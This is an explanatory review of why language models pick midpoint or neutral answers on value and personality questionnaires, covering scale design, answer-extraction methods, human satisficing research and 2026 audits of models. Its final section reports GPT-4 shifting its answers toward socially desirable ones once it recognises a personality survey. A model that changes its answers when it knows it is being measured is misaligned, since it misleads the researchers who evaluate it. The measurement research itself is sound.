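# Why Language Models Give Neutral Answers to Value Questionnaires, and How to Correct for It

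## Value questionnaires and how a language model answers them

A value questionnaire is a fixed list of questions or statements that researchers use to find out what people consider important or right. Respondents answer each item on a rating scale, and researchers convert the answers to numbers and average them. Psychologists and sociologists developed these questionnaires to compare people and countries. In recent years, researchers have also given them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to learn which values the models express. The models often choose the middle of the scale or decline to take a side. These answers are hard to interpret, partly because of the scales, some of which have no midpoint.

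### Scales with a middle and scales without one

The World Values Survey interviews samples of people around the world. Its 2017–2021 questionnaire includes the statement "Work should always come first, even if it means less spare time", with five answers from "agree strongly" through "neither agree nor disagree" to "disagree strongly". The third answer is a midpoint, the middle option of a rating scale with an odd number of options. Other statements, including one about whether men make better political leaders, have four options and no midpoint. Questions on whether abortion or tax cheating is justifiable use a scale from 1 to 10, which has no midpoint because its centre falls between 5 and 6. The question on freedom and equality is forced choice, meaning that respondents have to pick one of the two. An average over the whole survey therefore mixes items that have a midpoint with items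 that don't.

In these interviews, a respondent has to volunteer "don't know", because the interviewer may record it but must not read it out. A model normally sees a written list of options, and the researcher decides whether "don't know" is on it.

In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2003) treats values as goals that matter to a person across situations, some more than others. On this account, agree-disagree statements measure values poorly because different values can lead to the same opinion. His Portrait Values Questionnaire instead describes a person: "Being very successful is important to her. She likes to impress other people." Respondents rate how much this person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all".

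The response scale has six options, so it has no midpoint. Its numerical centre, 3.5, falls between "somewhat like me" and "a little like me", which both express some likeness, so a score near the centre is mild endorsement. The European Social Survey has included a version of the questionnaire since its first round, and GESIS, a German social science institute, lists "don't know" as an extra option in that version. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the survey's designers rewrote the items as single sentences for the round that began in 2025 but kept the response scale.

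Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) covers five areas of moral concern, such as care for others and loyalty to one's group. A typical item is "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue". Respondents choose from six options ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", again without a midpoint. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) gave the questionnaire's successor five options, with "moderately describes me" in the middle. A model's answer of 3 therefore indicates moderate endorsement of the statement, not neutrality.

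### Getting an answer out of a model

A language model takes in a text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. To give a model a questionnaire, a researcher has to turn it into a text, called the prompt. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave the Portrait Values Questionnaire to eight open models. Their prompt contains a line of instructions, one portrait of a person, the question of how much that person resembles "you", and the six possible answers on separate lines. It ends with a warning that a response worded differently from these answers is invalid.

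The researcher can then read the reply the model writes. A setting called temperature controls how random the reply is. At 0 the model always writes its most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. This affects how often the model chooses the midpoint. Suppose it gives a probability of 40% to the midpoint, 3, 20% each to 2 and 4, and 10% each to 1 and 5. At temperature 0 it answers 3 every time, but over a hundred runs at temperature 1 it answers 3 about forty times. Song and colleagues used temperature 0, whereas *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) describes repeated sampling from GPT-5 at temperature 1.

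The alternative is to skip the writing and read the probabilities directly, which yields the whole spread of answers from one query. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) sets out one such procedure:

1. Request the twenty most probable first tokens and keep those that are option letters.
2. Add up the probability of all twenty tokens and call the remainder *r*.
3. If *K* options are missing from the twenty, give each of them *r*/*K*, but never more than the least probable option that did appear.
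4. Rescale the result so that the options add up to 1.
5. If no option letter has a usable probability, treat all options as equally likely.

Because of step 5, a model that gives no usable answer is counted in the averages as if it had answered neutrally, since equal probabilities on a scale from 1 to 5 have a mean of exactly 3.

Some providers do not release token probabilities, and even when they do, the first token can mislead. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two failures. A reply may open with "I believe the answer is A", so its first token is not an option. Or it may open with "A" as an English article, which the scoring program counts as choosing option A. One remedy is to write the start of the model's reply for it. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) gave its Llama models the sentence "The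 answer would be" with each number from 1 to 5 in turn, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the five versions.

These choices change results. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of extracting an answer, using ten open-weight models and 32 million simulated responses to political surveys in the United States and Germany. It also presented the options with and without letters and in both orders, and measured how well a model's answers agreed across these variants (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 when answers were read from first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the model wrote its answer but could write only one of the valid options. A result that rests on first-token probabilities alone may therefore partly reflect the letters and their order. The study is limited as evidence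 about neutral answers, because three of its four surveys asked about vote choice, which has no midpoint, and the models were predicting other people's answers.

Researchers commonly deal with order effects by presenting the options in both orders. Song and colleagues listed them from high to low and from low to high, and averaged the two scores. This removes the advantage of the option at the top, but it can turn two extreme answers into a neutral score. A model that always picks the top option scores 6 in one order and 1 in the other, which averages to 3.5, the centre of the scale. Readers need the separate scores to see that both answers were extreme.

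Researchers can also choose whether to give the model one item per conversation or the whole form at once. Song and colleagues sent each item in its own prompt, so no answer could affect another. A person usually fills in the whole form. When a model does the same, its earlier answers become part of the text it uses to predict the next one. A run of 3s may then make another 3 more likely, so twenty midpoints from one conversation are weaker evidence than twenty from separate conversations.

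Replies sometimes fit none of the options. Some models begin "As an AI model I cannot...", and *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge* treats the opening "As" as an invalid token. Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong when they scored individual predictions, and excluded set-ups with more than 10% invalid answers from their other comparisons. Song and colleagues dropped one model from part of their study because it failed to respond so often. Rescaling the probabilities of the valid letters similarly removes whatever probability the model gave to refusing.

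A neutral answer is any answer that takes no side, including a refusal, "don't know", "it depends" and a midpoint labelled "neither agree nor disagree". A researcher who deletes refusals may therefore be deleting the neutrality that the study set out to measure. Interviewers for the World Values Survey record "don't know" and refusal under separate codes, and researchers can do the same with models.

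### Whose answer it is

To build a chatbot, developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict text. Given a survey question, it may continue with an answer or with the next question on the form. Later training, called post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions, behave as an assistant and observe its developer's rules.

Post-training also changes how a model fills in a questionnaire. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their post-trained versions, measuring how much of the variation in item scores was explained by the value each item measured. On the Portrait Values Questionnaire, the average was 42% for the base models and 61% for the post-trained ones. The increase disappeared when they reworded the items to make the value less obvious. Post-training seems to make models differentiate more sharply between values when the wording makes clear which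 value an item measures.

Prompts also differ in whose answer they request. In persona answering, the model answers as a described person, such as a man of a certain age, education and party. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* used 395 such personas. Ahnert and colleagues told their models to act as a political scientist predicting a described person's response. When a model answers as itself, the prompt uses "you" and describes nobody.

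Researchers can compare the answers a model gives for a persona with those of real people, but they have no such check for the answers it gives as itself. A midpoint answer also means different things in the two cases. If the prompt gives only a person's age and home state, a midpoint answer of 3 on an item about tradition may be the best available guess, but it reveals little about how the model would answer for itself.

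Song and colleagues gave models the questionnaire with and without a persona. Adding a persona moved the models' value scores in broadly the direction in which the corresponding human groups differ in the European Social Survey. But the shifts were more than three times as large as the human ones, each measured relative to the spread of its own profile. So a model can exaggerate when it plays a group, regardless of how it answers as itself. Research on neutral answers includes studies with and without personas, and a finding from one kind does not automatically hold for the other.

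### Four respondents with the same average

An average cannot show how often a respondent chose the middle. Three simple measures can. Take a scale from 1 to *k* with midpoint *m* = (*k* + 1)/2:

- The share of midpoint answers is the fraction of answers equal to *m*.
- The share of endpoint answers is the fraction equal to 1 or *k*.
- The mean distance from the midpoint is the average of |*x* − *m*| over all answers *x*. On a five-point scale it runs from 0 to 2.

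Each answer's distance from the centre has to be calculated before averaging, because otherwise answers on opposite sides cancel out. A six-point scale has no midpoint answer to count, and every answer is at least 0.5 from the centre at 3.5. None of the three measures includes refusals, so they need a separate count.

A reverse-keyed item is worded so that agreement indicates less of the trait. An example on a scale of respect for tradition is "Old customs should give way when they are inconvenient." Before averaging the answers, the researcher reverses the score on such an item. On a five-point scale, *x* becomes 6 − *x*, so a 4 counts as a 2. Not every questionnaire has reverse-keyed items. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* presents two brief portrait-style forms and specifies no reverse scoring.

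Suppose four respondents answer questionnaires on a five-point scale. One of them always answers 4, and only that respondent gets reverse-keyed items, which make up half of the questionnaire.

| Respondent | Average score | Midpoint answers | Endpoint answers | Mean distance from midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 3 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Answers 1 and 5 equally often | 3 | 0% | 100% | 2 |
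| Answers at random | 3 | 20% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Always answers 4 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The figures for the random respondent are expected values over many items. The respondent who always answers 4 agrees with everything but averages 3, because half the answers count as 4 and the other half are reverse-scored as 2. The respondent who alternates between 1 and 5 gives only extreme answers. Reporting only the average would make all four look neutral, though only the respondent who always answers 3 consistently chose the midpoint. The random respondent picks the midpoint one time in five by chance, which is a useful baseline for any claim that a model favours it.

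Even a respondent who answers every question with a 3 does not necessarily hold moderate views. They may be undecided, or they may have strong opinions they prefer to keep private. An employer may have told them to stay out of controversy. They may also be satisficing, which means saving effort by giving an answer that is good enough. People with moderate views may also score away from the middle. On the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, where each area runs from 0 to 30 with a midpoint of 15, the average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on care and 12.6 on purity.

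A language model may keep giving neutral answers for three main reasons. It may habitually choose answers near the middle regardless of an item's content, as some survey respondents do. Its developer may have taught it in post-training not to take sides, and it may do the same on questionnaires. Or its answers may accurately reflect a considered view that is moderate or undecided.

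## Why people choose the middle answer

The idea that a respondent can favour the middle regardless of the question comes from research on people. The two main explanations are that people choose the middle to save effort, and that people who are unsure move their answer towards what is typical, which can make it more accurate. Researchers have also asked people what they meant by a middle answer, and on unfamiliar topics most said it meant they had no opinion.

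### Saving effort

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick set out a theory of why people give poor answers to surveys. It begins with the work that a good answer takes. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divided that work into four steps, and Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, uses much the same ones:

1. Interpret the question.
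2. Search memory for relevant information.
3. Combine what comes to mind into a single judgement.
4. Translate the judgement into one of the answers on offer.

One statement in the World Values Survey is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time. A careful respondent considers what "always" covers, remembers evenings given up for work, decides whether they were worth it, and then chooses the option that fits. Krosnick calls this optimizing. Doing it for a hundred items is tiring, and many respondents have little reason to try so hard.

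Some respondents satisfice instead, a term Krosnick borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. In weak satisficing, respondents go through all four steps carelessly. In strong satisficing, they skip the second and third, so their answer doesn't depend on what they think about work. They pick an answer that will seem reasonable to the interviewer, or pick one at random.

*Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019) lists the behaviours that Krosnick's 1991 paper assigned to weak and strong satisficing. Weak satisficers choose the first acceptable option or agree with whatever statement they are given. Strong satisficers endorse the status quo, give every item in a set the same rating, answer "don't know" or choose at random. The list does not include the midpoint of a rating scale, and the closest option is the status quo, such as keeping a law as it is. By 1999 Krosnick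 described the neutral point of a scale, along with "don't know", as a "safe" answer that spares people the effort of taking a stand.

Satisficers therefore don't always choose the middle answer. They may instead agree with every statement, which can take as little thought as marking 3 every time. Krosnick reports that across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite, so some people evidently agreed with both.

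Krosnick expected satisficing to depend on the difficulty of the task and on the respondent's ability and motivation, and combined them in a ratio:

P(satisficing) = (*a*₁ × task difficulty) / (*a*₂ × ability × *a*₃ × motivation)

The constants *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ set how much each factor counts. Difficulty includes obscure wording, distractions and information that is hard to recall. Ability includes general skill at complex thinking and practice in thinking about the topic. Motivation rises with the personal importance of the topic and falls with fatigue.

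Because the formula multiplies ability by motivation, each matters most when the other is low. If the constants and the difficulty all equal 1, raising motivation from 1 to 2 lowers the result from 0.5 to 0.25 for a respondent with an ability of 2, but only from 0.25 to 0.125 for one with an ability of 4. The formula does not yield exact probabilities, since these units are invented and the result can exceed 1. Researchers can still test whether the factors work in the predicted direction and whether they reinforce each other.

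Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 articles, published between 1987 and 2015, that compared answer quality under conditions more or less likely to produce satisficing. Difficulty had a significant effect in 58 of the 78 articles that examined it, motivation in 39 of 57, and ability in 39 of 64. Of the 64 articles that examined more than one of these factors, half found that the factors interacted, as expected if their effects multiply.

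Support for the theory varies by behaviour. For "don't know" answers, 24 articles reported effects in the predicted direction and 8 in the opposite one. Only 25 articles looked at midpoints. Nine of them supported the theory and two contradicted it, so at least 14 did neither. This is favourable but limited evidence that people choose midpoints to save effort. Roberts and colleagues observe that researchers who fail to find the predicted pattern usually conclude that nobody in their survey was satisficing, rather than that the theory is wrong. This habit makes the theory hard to refute.

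### Shading an uncertain answer towards the average

People also drift towards the middle when they are trying to be accurate. When they judge the lengths of a series of lines, they tend to overestimate the short ones and underestimate the long ones. Psychologists call this central tendency bias. *On the Category Adjustment Model*, a critical study of the main explanation for the bias, traces the finding back to Hollingworth in 1910.

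The explanation comes from Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea, who in 2000 had people look at items that varied in length, width or shade and then reproduce them. Memory of a single item is inexact, but people who have seen the whole series also know roughly what is typical. On this account they combine the two sources, as a statistician using Bayes' rule would:

estimate = *w* × remembered value + (1 − *w*) × average of the series

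*w* = variance of the series / (variance of the series + variance of memory errors)

Suppose the lines average 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm and so a variance of 4. Someone remembers a line as 14 cm, and their memory errors also have a standard deviation of 2 cm. Then *w* is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, and the best estimate is 12 cm. If the memory errors have a standard deviation of 4 cm, *w* falls to 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 and the best estimate is 10.8 cm.

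Very long lines are rare in the series, so a line that someone remembers as 14 cm is more likely to be a shorter line remembered as too long than a longer line remembered as too short. People's answers move towards the centre because they allow for this, not because they are lazy. The adjustment makes their answers more accurate on average. In the first example, the average squared error is 4 for people who report the raw memory and 2 for people who use the formula.

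The same arithmetic can produce a midpoint on a questionnaire. Suppose a respondent takes the typical answer to be 3, with a variance of 1, and has a vague sense of being a 5 on one item, with an error variance of 4. Then *w* is 0.2 and the estimate is 3.4, which rounds to 3, so the answer doesn't show that the respondent leans clearly to one side. If the typical answer were 4, the same respondent would estimate 4.2 and choose 4. The estimate shifts towards whatever the respondent considers typical, which may often be the midpoint. Krosnick reports that on some scales people assume a typical person falls in the middle, and that some people place themselves near the middle regardless of the labels.

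There is little doubt that the effect exists, and *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment* (2021) calls it a "well-known empirical regularity". It has appeared when people estimated lines from memory but not when the lines were still in view, as we would expect if uncertainty causes it. The Bayesian explanation is more contested. *On the Category Adjustment Model* found no evidence in its dataset that people had learned the distribution of the items and used it in their judgements. In other experiments, answers shifted towards the previous item, which a learned long-run average does not explain.

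All these experiments concern sizes and shades, which have correct values. Applying the formula to opinions assumes that people have views but are unsure what they are. That is plausible for questions they have never considered, but less plausible for questions they often argue about.

### Experiments that add or remove the middle option

Researchers usually study midpoints with a split-ballot experiment, in which a random half of the sample gets a question with a middle option and the other half gets the same question without it. Presser and Schuman published a well-known set of these experiments in 1980. In one, they asked whether marijuana laws should become stricter or less strict, and offered only some respondents the option of keeping the laws "the same as now". Interviewers still recorded a middle answer if someone volunteered it.

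*Middle alternatives revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) recounts that more people chose the middle answer when interviewers offered it. The balance between the two sides hardly changed, which suggests that the middle option drew people from both sides in similar proportions. "Don't know" answers differed by an average of only 2%, which was not statistically significant. Kalton, Roberts and Holt ran six such tests for *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions* (1980) and found small changes in the balance, in no consistent direction.

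Such results have two opposite explanations, and the percentages alone can't show which is right. Suppose 30% of people choose the middle answer when it is offered and 10% volunteer it when it is not. The remaining 20% may have opinions but choose the middle when they can because it is easier, or they may be neutral and take a side only because the shorter list forces them to.

If people choose the midpoint mainly as an easy way out, offering it should make answers noisier. *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data* (O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic, 2000) tested this with an experiment in the 1992 Eurobarometer, a European opinion survey, using agree-disagree items about science and technology. Offering a middle option reduced random error, which made the answers more reliable. It did not affect their validity, meaning how well they measured the attitude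 in question.

In 2009 Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas asked people who had chosen the middle answer whether they leaned to one side. Counting the leaners as mild supporters or opponents made the measure less valid. According to Sturgis and colleagues, they concluded that "respondents who placed themselves at the midpoint belonged there". In *Middle Alternatives and Measurement Validity* (2020), Wang and Krosnick used data from six telephone surveys and found that removing the middle option lowered data quality for some types of question. They also found that a follow-up question about leanings helped slightly when the middle option was "neither good nor bad".

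Krosnick co-authored all three studies. Their results are some evidence against the suggestion that people choose the midpoint to avoid thinking, though they don't rule out that some people do.

### Asking people what they meant

Sturgis and colleagues asked people more directly what they meant by the middle answer. In the spring of 2008, interviewers in Britain asked each of 3,113 people one of three questions. The questions were about satisfaction with the European Commission, the importance of being at the forefront of nanotechnology, and whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweigh its dangers. Each had five options, with "neither/nor" in the middle. Interviewers then asked anyone who chose the middle option a follow-up question, with the answers "I don't really have an opinion on this issue", "I have an opinion which is right in the middle on this issue" and "neither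 of the above".

Only 16% of the middle answers about the European Commission expressed a neutral opinion, as did 13% of those about nanotechnology and 25% of those about modified food. Nearly all the other middle answers came from people with no opinion. About 30% of the people asked about the Commission chose the middle answer, so only about 5% of those asked held a neutral opinion on it.

These people could have said "don't know", which interviewers accepted though it was not on the printed card. Sturgis and colleagues think many were too embarrassed to admit they didn't know. People who chose the midpoint to mean "don't know" reported more interest in politics or science than those who said "don't know" at once, although the difference for nanotechnology was just short of statistical significance. Satisficing theory predicts the reverse, because interest should raise motivation.

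To test whether people had chosen the midpoint only because the card didn't list "don't know", the researchers surveyed 2,084 more people and printed that option on the card for half of them. On the Commission question, "don't know" answers rose by seven percentage points, but midpoint answers stayed as common as before. The increase came from the options that take a side. This fits a concern discussed in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) that such an option, though meant for people who have no opinion, may also invite others to satisfice.

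The study has two weaknesses as evidence about midpoints in general. Sturgis and colleagues deliberately chose topics that few people think about, so the share of hidden "don't knows" should be lower on familiar topics. Also, "I don't really have an opinion" is the easiest reply to the follow-up question, so some people who chose the midpoint to save effort may have given that reply for the same reason.

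Other research confirms that people read the midpoint in different ways. The review *Neither agree nor disagree* (Kankaraš and Capecchi, 2024) cites a 2015 study in which Nadler, Weston and Voyles compared a five-point scale with a four-point scale plus a separate "no opinion" option. Participants chose "neither" on the first scale more often than "no opinion" on the second. They most often said the midpoint meant "no opinion", "don't care", "unsure" or "neutral".

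Kankaraš and Capecchi found no consensus on whether scales should have a midpoint, but in their own experiments the midpoint improved the measurements slightly. They used 108 statements measuring twelve personality traits. In the first experiment, 2,970 people in the United States and Britain answered on either a five-point scale or a four-point scale without a midpoint. The average reliability coefficient was 0.83 with the midpoint and 0.82 without it. In the second experiment, 1,606 Americans answered some of the statements on both scales, in random order.

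When the second experiment removed the midpoint, more than 90% of the midpoint answers became a plain "agree" or "disagree", and the rest became "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". On topics where most people agreed with the statements, such as confidence in their own abilities, those who had chosen the midpoint also tended towards "agree". Many of them seem to have had a slight leaning that the five-point scale hid. The midpoint worked least well for honesty and agreeableness, where the statements concern lying, cheating or treating others badly. Kankaraš and Capecchi suspect that a minority used it there as an "escape" from an embarrassing answer.

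They found no sign of satisficing or of hidden "don't knows". Their method made the first result likely, because they had excluded people who finished in under six minutes and people who did badly on a set of checks, which included control questions such as whether they fly to the International Space Station. Those are the people most likely to satisfice. The absence of hidden "don't knows" is easier to accept and does not contradict the British study, because most people have some idea of whether they are tidy or talkative, but few have a view on nanotechnology policy. What a midpoint means seems to depend heavily on how much the respondent has thought about the topic.

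### What a human midpoint can mean

Martinsson (2019), in *Scale mid points*, lists reasons from earlier studies for choosing the midpoint: ambivalence, indifference, little interest in the topic and lack of knowledge. Höhne and Krebs (2020), in *Mismatching middle options*, distinguish midpoints that indicate indifference from those that indicate ambivalence. The label "neither/nor" suits indifference better than "partly/partly" does. But a label cannot fully settle why someone chose the midpoint. *I have to pick a percentage now*, which draws on 20 in-depth interviews about survey answers, notes that researchers have called midpoints a "dumping ground" for many kinds of response.

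The table shows the main possibilities for an answer of 3 on a five-point scale. The remarks are invented.

| Meaning | What the respondent might say | Is 3 the right score? |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate view | "I've thought about it and I'm in between." | Yes |
| Ambivalence | "I strongly agree with half of it and strongly disagree with the rest." | Only as an average, because it hides two strong feelings |
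| Indifference | "I don't mind either way." | Yes for direction, but it does not show how little the person cares |
| No opinion | "I've never thought about it." | No, the answer is missing |
| Refusal | "I'd rather not tell you." | No, the real view could be anywhere on the scale |
| Low effort | "Three will do." | No, the real view could be anywhere on the scale |
| Uncertain estimate | "Maybe a 5, but I'm really not sure." | No, the person leans to one side |

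Researchers who average the answers treat all seven as if they were the first. With personality statements, people also commonly read the middle answer as "it depends", as Kankaraš and Capecchi mention in their review. Someone who is talkative with friends and silent at work may choose 3 because the statement leaves out the circumstances.

### What satisficing predicts

Of these meanings, low effort has the most developed theory behind it, and its predictions apply to any respondent whose difficulty, ability and motivation a researcher can vary or measure. If respondents choose midpoints to save effort:

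- Midpoints should become more common as questions get harder to understand or the topics less familiar.
- They should become rarer as ability or motivation rises, and the drop should be largest where the other of the two is low.
- They should become more common towards the end of a long questionnaire, provided that the respondent tires.
- The same respondents should take other shortcuts, such as answering "don't know" or agreeing with two opposite statements.
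- Without a midpoint, respondents should turn to another easy answer. Their choices should then depend on the order and wording of the options more than on the content of the item.
- More thought should replace midpoints with answers that fit the respondent's other answers.

The last two predictions most clearly distinguish satisficing from a moderate view. Someone who has thought about an issue and reached a moderate view should give the same answer after thinking again, and should choose an option close to the middle if the midpoint is removed.

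An unsure respondent who shades answers towards the average is harder to tell apart from a satisficer, because more thought may move both of them off the midpoint. But more thought helps the unsure respondent only if it brings up new information. The unsure respondent's answers should also stay in roughly the right order, with stronger views scoring further from the centre, whereas under strong satisficing the answers are unrelated to the respondent's views. People who use the midpoint to hide ignorance should do so most on topics they feel they ought to know about. A researcher can test the prediction about thought on a language model by varying how much the model reasons before it answers.

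## How often models choose the middle, and where they do not

Two 2026 audits counted how often language models chose the midpoint when they filled in a survey of Lithuanian employees. On average, the models chose it nearly twice as often as the employees did, and they rarely chose the ends of the scale. In both audits, the models answered questions about work in the role of a person described to them, so the figures may not hold for a model that answers a value questionnaire as itself. In other studies, models leaned towards one end of the scale or chose the most common human answer even more often than people did.

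### Midpoints in a workplace survey

In 2020, 263 employees filled in four questionnaires about their attitudes to change at work, their engagement and their performance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave the questionnaires' 68 items to 37 models in August 2026. Each model answered as 100 of the employees. Each prompt described one employee in 11 fields, such as age, education and role, and the model returned all 68 answers at once, with its reasoning set to a minimum. Fifty-one items had five options and 17 had seven, so every item had a midpoint.

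The employees chose the midpoint in 21% of their answers and an endpoint in 27%. On average, the models chose the midpoint in about 38% of their answers, 17 percentage points more than the employees, and an endpoint in about 5%, 22 points less. Someone answering these items at random would choose the midpoint 19% of the time, so the employees were close to chance and the average model was at about twice that rate. All 37 models chose the midpoint more often than the employees did, by 5 points for DeepSeek 3.2 and up to 29 points for MiniMax M3 and Nova 2 Lite.

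The models also varied their answers less from item to item. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers across the questionnaires averaged 1.19 for the employees and 0.79 for the models. A low standard deviation alone does not show that a respondent is neutral, because always answering 4 and always answering 3 both give a standard deviation of 0.

These figures may understate how often models choose the midpoint by default. In pilot runs, several models kept answering 3 on the five-point items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore told all models to use the full range of the scale and not to adjust their answers to look good. They later gave six models a stronger instruction that asked for extreme answers and the natural variability of a real person. Midpoints fell from 37% to 32% of answers, and endpoints rose from 4% to 10%, still well below the employees' 27%. Showing the models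 the answers of three real employees made almost no difference.

In the second audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 47 models that write text and 14 "decision models", which instead return a probability for each option. The median text-writing model chose the midpoint 38% of the time and an endpoint 3% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini chose an endpoint 2.4% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the employees. Every model chose the midpoint at least as often as the employees.

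The October audit used the same employees as the first audit and reused its answers for 36 of the 47 text-writing models, so it is not an independent confirmation. One of the 11 new models, GPT-6 Luna, chose the midpoint 45% of the time and almost never chose an endpoint.

### Avoiding the ends without choosing the middle

A model can avoid the ends of a five-point scale without choosing the midpoint, by answering 2 or 4. The table shows how much the rates of avoiding the ends and choosing the midpoint can differ. The figures for MiniMax M3 and Llama 4 Maverick are approximate because they combine the employees' shares with each model's rounded difference from those shares.

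| Respondent | Endpoint answers | Midpoint answers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 27% | 21% |
| Random answers (expected) | 37% | 19% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 28% |
| Clef (decision model) | 0% | 22% |
| Solar Decide Flash (decision model) | 20% | 35% |

MiniMax M3 and Llama 4 Maverick were almost equally unlikely to choose an endpoint, but MiniMax M3 chose the midpoint nearly twice as often. Solar Decide Flash chose the midpoint more often than Llama 4 Maverick, but it also gave many endpoint answers.

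The scoring is probably the main reason that Clef, more clearly than any other model, seems to avoid the ends of the scale without favouring the middle. By default, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave a decision model one answer by taking the probability-weighted average of the options and rounding it, which pulls answers away from the ends. If a model gives 60% to option 5 and 20% each to options 4 and 3, the average is 4.4, so its answer is recorded as 4, even though 5 is the most probable. Averaged over the 100 personas, Clef's probabilities were close to the distribution of the employees' real answers, so the endpoint answers seem to have disappeared mainly because of the rounding.

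A model can use very little of the scale without being neutral. Of the 30 employees who rated the statement "I don't like changes" in the August audit, 8 chose 1, 13 chose 2, 8 chose 3 and one chose 4. When GPT-5.4-mini answered repeatedly as these employees, it chose 2, or mild disagreement, in 552 of 560 answers. Its average of 1.99 was close to the employees' 2.07, but their answers varied much more. Using a narrower part of the scale than the comparison group does is called scale compression.

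### How much the personas explain

Some of this compression may be reasonable guesswork, because the profiles in the audits were poor predictors of a person's answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a statistical model to the profiles and answers of 163 employees and used it to predict the answers of the other 100. It did only 1.0% better than predictions that ignored the profiles and used the overall frequency of each answer. A sensible guess would therefore often be the typical answer rather than an extreme one.

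But the typical answer is not always the midpoint, and the models did not simply reproduce the typical answer. In the August audit, their answers were on average 0.49 points lower than the employees'. They also gave too much weight to some details in the profiles. Employees who rated the changes at work as more relevant to them were slightly less likely to say that they disliked change (a correlation of −0.14), but in the models' answers the average correlation was −0.72. Song and colleagues' models similarly exaggerated group differences when they answered the Portrait Values Questionnaire with personas. Guesswork can therefore account for part of the narrow range, but it does not explain why models chose the midpoint so often.

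### Models answering value questions as themselves

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten commercial models 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each and without a persona. Twenty-one of the questions were Schwartz's portraits, which have no midpoint, though a model can still avoid taking a side by refusing to answer.

Refusals ranged from 0.8% of answers for Mistral's large model to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, and were concentrated on a few questions. For eight questions, at least one model gave no usable answer in 20 attempts. Most were about controversial topics or specific institutions, and four were also among the questions that people most often left unanswered. Without these eight questions, the refusal rate fell from 12.2% to 4.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 20.8% to 11.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

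The models also differed in how consistently they answered. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77% of the questions it answered, while DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%. Wightman and colleagues used each model's most frequent answer in their main analysis, which hides this difference.

They then scored from 0 to 1 how close these answers were to those of 50,116 survey respondents. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.75 and GPT-5.5 about 0.6. A higher score does not necessarily mean a model shares more of people's views, because an answer near the middle is never far from anyone's. If people's answers were spread evenly over five options, a model that always answered 3 would score 0.76 under this formula, and one that always answered 5 would score 0.60. Researchers would need to count the central answers separately to distinguish agreement with people from neutrality.

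### Answers that move towards an end

Social desirability bias, a tendency to choose answers that make the respondent look good, can move a model away from the middle. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, using models that are now old, including GPT-4. They gave the models a 100-item personality questionnaire with a five-point scale, used much the same instructions as people receive, and varied the number of items in each prompt.

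When GPT-4 received one item at a time, its average scores on the five personality traits were between 2.87 and 3.64, fairly near the midpoint. When it received 20 items at a time, its score for agreeableness rose from 3.64 to 4.41 and its score for neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. All five traits moved in the direction people consider desirable. The average shift was 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile. This shift is the difference between GPT-4's scores in the two conditions, not between GPT-4's scores and people's.

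The shift seems to depend on whether the prompt reveals what the questionnaire measures. Telling GPT-4 that it was completing a personality survey had about the same effect as giving it five items at once. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify five random items as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. A tendency to agree with items explains only part of the shift, because GPT-4 still moved by 0.54 standard deviations in the desirable direction when Salecha and colleagues reverse-keyed every item.

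The effect varied between models. Going from one item to ten moved Llama 2's scores by 0.18 human standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62 and GPT-4's by 1.06. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), co-author Johannes Eichstaedt says that effects as large as GPT-4's never occur in people.

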